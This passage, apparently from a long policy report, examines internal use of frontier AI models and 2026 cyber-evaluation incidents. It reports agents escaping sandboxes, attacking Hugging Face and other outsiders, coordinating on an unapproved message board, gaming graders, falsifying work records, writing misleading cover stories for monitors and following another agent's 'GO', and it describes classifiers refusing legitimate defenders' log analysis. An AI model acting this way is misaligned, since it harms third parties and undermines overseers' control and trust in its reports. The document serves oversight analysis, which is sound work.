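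Chan has worked with senior people at the companies he criticizes. The day before the briefing, he published a paper on automated AI research whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies have acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards during the tests that led to break-ins. Those tests are better evidence of how companies evaluate models than of how they supervise coding agents in everyday work. On that question, the survey answers and METR's finding that monitoring varied in quality support Chan's charge more strongly. The charge has fit OpenAI less well since August.

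### What developers could disclose

Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because internal use leaves little public evidence. Customers complain about a released model, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that almost all information about an internal model comes from the company, and only when it chooses to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power stations, where American regulators keep inspectors on site.

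Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies write a system card before internal use as well as before release, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They also suggested testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and giving staff different levels of access according to need. A dedicated team would supervise internal use day to day, and a board would oversee decisions about it.

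Charnock and colleagues worked out in more detail what a company should report. They drew up questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, such as how long agents run without human direction and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones. They gave priority to four questions that they thought would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

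- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question becomes more important as agents write more of the code. A company has some protection against sabotage if people check every change to training, but it may have very little if agents approve one another's work.

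Charnock's team proposes that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details, while the public would get a summary. Publishing a description of the monitoring system, for example, could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Publishing how much computing power a company devotes to internal research could also provoke rivals to speed up their own research.

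The team acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports without access to the models, but thinks developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This may underestimate the temptation to mislead, since a company about to sell a new model has strong reasons to describe its safeguards favourably. The team does recognise a subtler problem, that a company might avoid looking too closely at its own practices if it had to publish what it found.

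OpenAI already voluntarily discloses figures on agents' success rates and daily use, which cover part of the section on usage. It also supports requiring developers to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models permanently for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

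The sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They blamed reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat, including by getting past safety restrictions. They also reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for monitors. If that is common, it undermines one of METR's main reasons for reassurance, that models still had to plan in words a monitor could read.

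Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article named none of the employees and included no response from executives to the claim about profits.

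Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small part of two large companies and may not be typical. They also describe tests that outsiders can't examine. Their account is still plausible, given that GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its written reasoning and that OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

There are good reasons to use a model internally first. The users are known employees, they are far fewer than the customers would be, and the company can withdraw the model without breaking anyone else's product. An unreleased OpenAI model known for its mathematics had, among other things, published test results that it had been told to keep private. OpenAI withdrew it from staff, improved the safeguards and then put it back into use, according to a safety researcher at the company quoted by Transformer. A public release might have exposed millions of people to the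 same fault. Internal use also keeps a model away from criminals, which is a substantial benefit when the model is as good at cyberattacks as Astra.

Using a model inside the company first mainly reduces misuse by customers. It does little to prevent theft, and it can increase the danger from the model itself, because staff give it more access and sometimes apply fewer safeguards. The public may also learn of problems late. OpenAI disclosed the mathematics model's misbehaviour at least ten weeks after it happened, by Transformer's count, and had celebrated the model's results in the meantime.

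Withdrawing an internal model may also get harder as staff come to rely on it. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves, because a developer that automates its own research can pull further ahead of its rivals. A company could then say it was withholding a model out of caution while using that model to build a stronger one.

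Internal use is a cautious first step only if the company tests the model beforehand, limits what it can reach and lets someone outside the company check. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which companies would offer outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. That would share some of the benefits, but the full model would still run inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work, a precaution taken before there is a model to steal or misuse.

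## What happened when models were tested with safeguards off?

Testers often remove some safeguards for capability evaluations, because a classifier that blocks hacking requests would also block most of a hacking test. They also give the model tools and plenty of time, and tell it to attack a target. This is safe only if the test environment keeps the model from reaching real systems.

The people who build that environment have to guess how strong to make it, because they don't know what the model can break into until they run the test. Cybersecurity tests are also unusually likely to bring out risky behaviour. They favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each found that models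 in such tests had attacked people or organisations unconnected to the tests.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must develop a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Agents often need to install software, so the company let them download it from an internal package service. That service had its own internet connection, and many agents shared a login to the service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes this setup as a balance between security and usefulness, based on what the company then understood about the threat. But agents could leave notes for one another in the service, and they could reach the web by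 exploiting flaws in it.

The trouble started in training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to get online through the package service but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found and answered such notes. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

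OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
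| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

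The responders' decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend. They had already traced the activity to a test and knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved. An agent had gained administrator access to the package service the day before. An outage a week later led OpenAI to open a security incident.

In July, OpenAI treated the problem as a set of software flaws and closed the ones it had found. But agents still shared a service connected to the internet, and the company had not looked into why they were misusing it. On 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents got back online by exploiting another flaw.

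The missed warning in May did further harm. The internal research model behind most of the July attack was in training while the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of that model's training runs, and that the training rewarded them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Stopping the run in May would have closed a security hole and might also have kept the model from learning to look for others.

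### The attack on Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents joined the rebuilt message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board.

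The agents that joined had usually been stuck on impossible tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without completing the task. They then read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the software. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of whom delegated parts of their work.

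Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to find solutions online, but also describes the worry about scoring. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the flag.

Agents first took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. Then, between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login details and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing at the same time, played a smaller part and copied some private data into a public dataset.

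Some agents refused to join and described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning. Others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. One paused over this, then took another agent's "GO" on the message board as permission to resume. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an approved tool, and now thinks this training carried over to unapproved channels.

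Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This matters because investigators used logs like these to reconstruct the whole incident.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and identified the attacker as a system of AI agents without knowing whose model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The alert at OpenAI on 19 July came from a different attack, in which agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its models were responsible for the Hugging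 Face intrusion.

### Which protections could have stayed on

OpenAI's later analysis suggests that the tasks themselves were one cause. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. It had allowed some of them far more than any customer gets because it wanted to see the most its models could do. On tasks they couldn't solve, agents spent the extra effort looking for workarounds.

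OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and software that surround a model in its products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

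Third, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had not covered these tests. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system with this incident in mind, an advantage it will not have with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The alert might also have come too late for Modal's customer, whose application the agents took over on 9 July. And someone would have had to act on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

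Even so, the findings make the testing dilemma less severe. A classifier that blocks hacking ruins a hacking test, but a monitor that watches for activity outside the test does not lower the score, and an instruction to leave other people's systems alone shouldn't either. OpenAI had turned off or left out protections of every kind, including some it could have kept.

### Anthropic's open connection

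OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it made them public on 30 July.

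In each case, a model had to find a flag on a fictional company's systems. The test environment came from Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, and neither had checked.

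Six runs ended in break-ins at three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but the figure does not show how often a model attacks outsiders once it is online, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained access. The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its intended target and found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. In four separate runs it attacked the company, and in one it deleted a user's account.
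- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it within an hour. It then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it decided that the internet it could see was simulated.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

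Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It meant that people had set up the test badly and that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe the prompt. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped without help, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### Was it an operational failure?

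The argument for Anthropic's July view is strong but incomplete. The models did not break out of anything, and none of this would have happened in a sealed environment. Ordinary checks could have caught the error, such as testing the connection before each evaluation or watching the logs during it. That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a large security drive. It later admitted that the drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

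The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also blames the set-up, specifically the supply chain for evaluations, because a single partner had built all the environments involved. This explains how the models got online but doesn't explain what they did once they were there.

In September, Anthropic published a longer study and withdrew much of its earlier defence. The researchers replayed the incidents from various points, changing the evidence the models saw. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

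When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% of it that way. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but not much less likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that a computer was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

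Anthropic also had less reason to be reassured by its research model than it had thought. When researchers replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. They could not tell whether the model had many such chances to stop and was likely to take one eventually, or whether it might have continued indefinitely.

Other replays partly support the original explanation, because better instructions would have changed what happened. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed the rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in those cases the model mostly browsed and read data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. Information about permission affected the model's behavior much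 more than evidence that the target was real, and Anthropic's prompt had not addressed permission.

The models also lacked a way to give up. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in test records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it. During the run, it tried to quit seven more times, and it also broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. When researchers later let the internal research model quit without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding its target offline.

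Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure, and another version without them. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

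Anthropic's original label therefore describes only part of what happened. Human error gave the models internet access, and the models' own failings then led to attacks that lasted for hours. Anthropic now accepts both points, but still maintains that the models never pursued goals beyond their assigned task or tried to evade oversight. That distinguishes these cases from the one at OpenAI, where agents tried to falsify their records.

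### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation, so the results offer a check on the operational explanation. From 25 to 28 July, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* by the programmer Willison (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

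Agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The maintainer refused. The AI Security Institute knows of no resulting harm.

No faulty connection or false statement about internet access explains this behaviour, so the test is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 misbehaved mainly because Anthropic had misled it. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic had found that a plain statement of fact did stop the model from taking its original route, so such warnings seem to work only in some situations.

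The institute noticed the problem within three days, much sooner than either company had. But it had started the test four days after OpenAI's disclosure, with safeguards off and internet access allowed, and it had no system to stop an agent as it acted. It is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its evaluations. It has also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

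### How long it took to notice and to tell

| Incident | Access given | Main safeguards missing | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Package service, with no internet access intended | Monitoring of agents' reasoning; a second barrier behind the package service | Hugging Face saw the intrusion; an OpenAI alert led to the source | 11 days after agents got back online; about eight weeks after the first signs |
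| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6, January | Open internet by mistake | Check that the sandbox was sealed; a working way to quit | Anthropic, in a second search | About seven months |
| Anthropic, three later models, from April | Open internet by mistake | Check that the sandbox was sealed; limits in the prompt; live monitoring | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
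| UK AI Security Institute, July | Open internet on purpose | Live monitoring; finer network controls | The institute | Up to three days |

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to discover its incidents, partly because its models did less to attract attention. They used basic methods, each worked alone, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own in July, which is a strong argument for disclosure.

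Within three days of identifying the incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and within six it told the public. OpenAI also went public quickly, two days after its alert, but its record on other incidents is worse. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

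OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites until Reuters reported it in September, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Better monitoring can fix slow detection, but it doesn't help a website's owner if the company decides not to disclose what it found.

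### New rules for testing

Anthropic paused tests of unreleased models by outside partners after the July incidents. Before letting them resume, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox, without internet access unless the test needs it, and confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.
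- Have the model try to break out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that every task has a solution.
- State which systems the model may touch, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

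Each rule addresses a failure from that summer, though some will be hard to follow. Requiring tasks to be solvable would have removed much of what drove agents to the message board at OpenAI. But as Wijk and colleagues point out, it is not always easy to tell whether an attacker can exploit a given flaw. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, or it may be the one that reveals a dangerous new ability. Dropping all such tasks will make tests safer but less informative.

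Written limits may also become less effective as a run continues. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder of the rules was the last thing it had read. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped 40% of the time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start would need to be backed up by continuous monitoring.

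Anthropic therefore built a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitoring still relies on people to stop the work, although the company wants to automate shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI also rebuilt the environment, removing the package service from the research systems where the agents had run. Risky code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. The company is training models to report broken tasks and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It is also drawing up clearer rules on who must be told about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address the errors of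 May and June most directly.

Both companies paused some training while they made changes. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused once in the summer and again in September.

### Early evidence on the new safeguards

Researchers told Axios that stronger security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither the company nor the maker of the package service had known about, and a more capable model would probably find more. It therefore also matters whether models still try to get out.

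Newer models do seem less inclined to, as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol suggested. Anthropic built simulations based on the summer's incidents and found a similar improvement:

| Share of simulated runs | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one severely harmful action in a hacking task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempted to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |

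Almost a third is still a high rate for severely harmful actions, though Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke them. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests. This makes the results hard to apply to the real internet, where Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion and was wrong.

Another simulation supports the effort to clean up training. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring did in 38% of runs. Rewarding a model for cheating can apparently lead it to attack outsiders for a better score. In a review that began in April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments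 as faulty. It has since found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such environments as false alarms.

The evidence on monitors is mixed. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes, which is a problem for any company that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring as its main protection.

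Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and most of it comes from replays and simulations of attacks they already knew about. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four, which is reassuring about the past. The company's review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find several sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, and models had exploited the errors.

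## Does limiting who can use a model work?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in testing can still release the model to only some people. Companies have tried this most in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills. Developers try to give defenders a head start by limiting access.

| Who gets the model | Main purpose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A few vetted partners | Let the makers of important software fix flaws before attackers have a similar model | The partners' own security, and how fast they can repair what they find |
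| Tiers of verified users | Give many more professionals the abilities they need while refusing criminals | Reliable checks on who users are and what they do with the model |
| The public, behind classifiers | Allow harmless uses and block dangerous ones | Classifiers that can tell the two apart and withstand jailbreaks |
| Anyone, as open weights | Let people run the model privately, without the developer's permission | Removing dangerous abilities before release, because the developer can do nothing afterwards |

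In the first three cases the developer can also withdraw the model. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, when it suspended two models for all customers after an order from the US Commerce Department. It later restored them.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

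Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some might not take care to release theirs safely. It also had no classifiers good enough to stop the public from misusing its own model. It planned to try new classifiers on a less dangerous model first.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including many in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

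Some users were harder to classify as defenders. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, citing Axios, reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had the model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was trying to block Anthropic as a supplier. British intelligence services had it too. The NSA is responsible for electronic surveillance, so it could exploit unknown software flaws for spying as well as repair them.

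The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary. Others suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which people compared Mythos Preview to GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced but held back over safety concerns. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

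Most of the evidence is against Schneier's view, which implies that withholding Mythos Preview protected very little because attackers could have used other models. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute reported that no earlier model had completed both of its simulated network attacks. But the restriction reduced only part of the danger, because Anthropic concedes that public models can already find large numbers of flaws. It says Mythos Preview stands out in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in turning flaws into working attacks.

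### Unauthorized access within days

A small group of outsiders was using Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's practices, leaked from another company, to guess where to find the model. It had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later.

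Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's environment, so it may have learned of the problem from someone outside the company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The group did no known damage, but it gained access without defeating any of the model's safeguards. Each partner brings its own staff and suppliers, so more people could leak access as the list of partners grows. The list had reached about 200 organisations by the summer, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The failure was still less serious than a theft of the model's parameters, because a company can close an account but cannot recall a stolen copy.

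### What the delay achieved

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners that owned the affected software could repair it themselves. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anyone who installs such updates benefits, even without access to the model.

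Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By the same date, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Somebody had to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair, which took two weeks on average for a serious one. Maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

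In May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 97 flaws of all severities as fixed (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By late August it listed 421, but Anthropic's more detailed ledger showed only 202. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, pointed out the mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

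Garrity also calculated that less than 1% of the project's 26,153 findings had been fixed, but Anthropic (2026) counts every suspected flaw in that total, before anyone has checked it. A fairer measure is the share fixed among the roughly 2,300 findings that the ledger listed as reported or fixed, which was about 9%. His point about severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after finding that many were duplicates.

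The delay therefore helped most where a partner could repair its own code. It did less for the open-source projects that much of the internet relies on, because they were short of people, which a longer delay alone would not have changed. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in June and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

How long the head start lasts depends largely on other developers. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

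### The public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic also offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards removed, first to the Glasswing partners.

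In early tests of Fable 5, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get around the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. One testing partner made single requests for help with cyberattacks, using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they do much harm. To help with this, it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, a loss of privacy that business customers have to accept.

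The timing of the release is harder to explain. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it needed "highly robust safeguards" before a general release, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. A week later, it described its own safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, so the earlier statement may have been cautious. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic had improved the safeguards that week or lowered its standard.

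In October, Anthropic added levels of access between its partners and the public by dividing its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers, with different degrees of access to its most capable models. Its newer Mythos 5.2 is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, while releasing the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

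### When safeguards block defenders

Fable 5's classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but at launch they redirected most requests about biology and chemistry. A biologist could therefore be unable to use the new model for most of a day's work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

Hugging Face ran into the same problem while responding to the July break-in. It wanted AI models to analyse its log of the attack, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. It first tried leading commercial models. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

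Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attack data nor the stolen passwords and keys it referred to had to leave the company.

This is one company's experience, and nobody has published figures on how often defenders run into such refusals. Others plausibly do too, because a classifier that uses only the text of a request has little basis for telling defenders from attackers when both send the same text. Verified access can solve this by adding information about who is asking. Anthropic had started its verification programme by May, but that kind of programme helps in an emergency only if the victim has already joined. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. It also wrote that its experience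 was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Who gains when open models catch up

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company's account "stirred up the AI world". The account strengthened the case for broad access made by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, and other supporters of open models. They have a commercial interest, since Hugging Face's business is hosting such models. But they are right that an attacker can choose a model without safeguards, as OpenAI's agents in effect had in July, while a defender who follows the rules gets refusals.

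Who benefits from a restriction changes over time. Until a comparable open-weight model exists, vetted partners have an ability that most criminals lack. Other defenders also lack it, but they still get the partners' repairs. Once a comparable open model appears, criminals can use it, and restrictions on hosted models mostly hold back people who would have followed the rules anyway, so attackers gain if developers have not widened access by then.

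Defenders can also use the open model if they have the hardware and the skill. Readers of Hugging Face's account wondered how much equipment a small organisation would need. Restricting hosted models may therefore leave some defenders without a suitable model, while a large company can run the open one instead.

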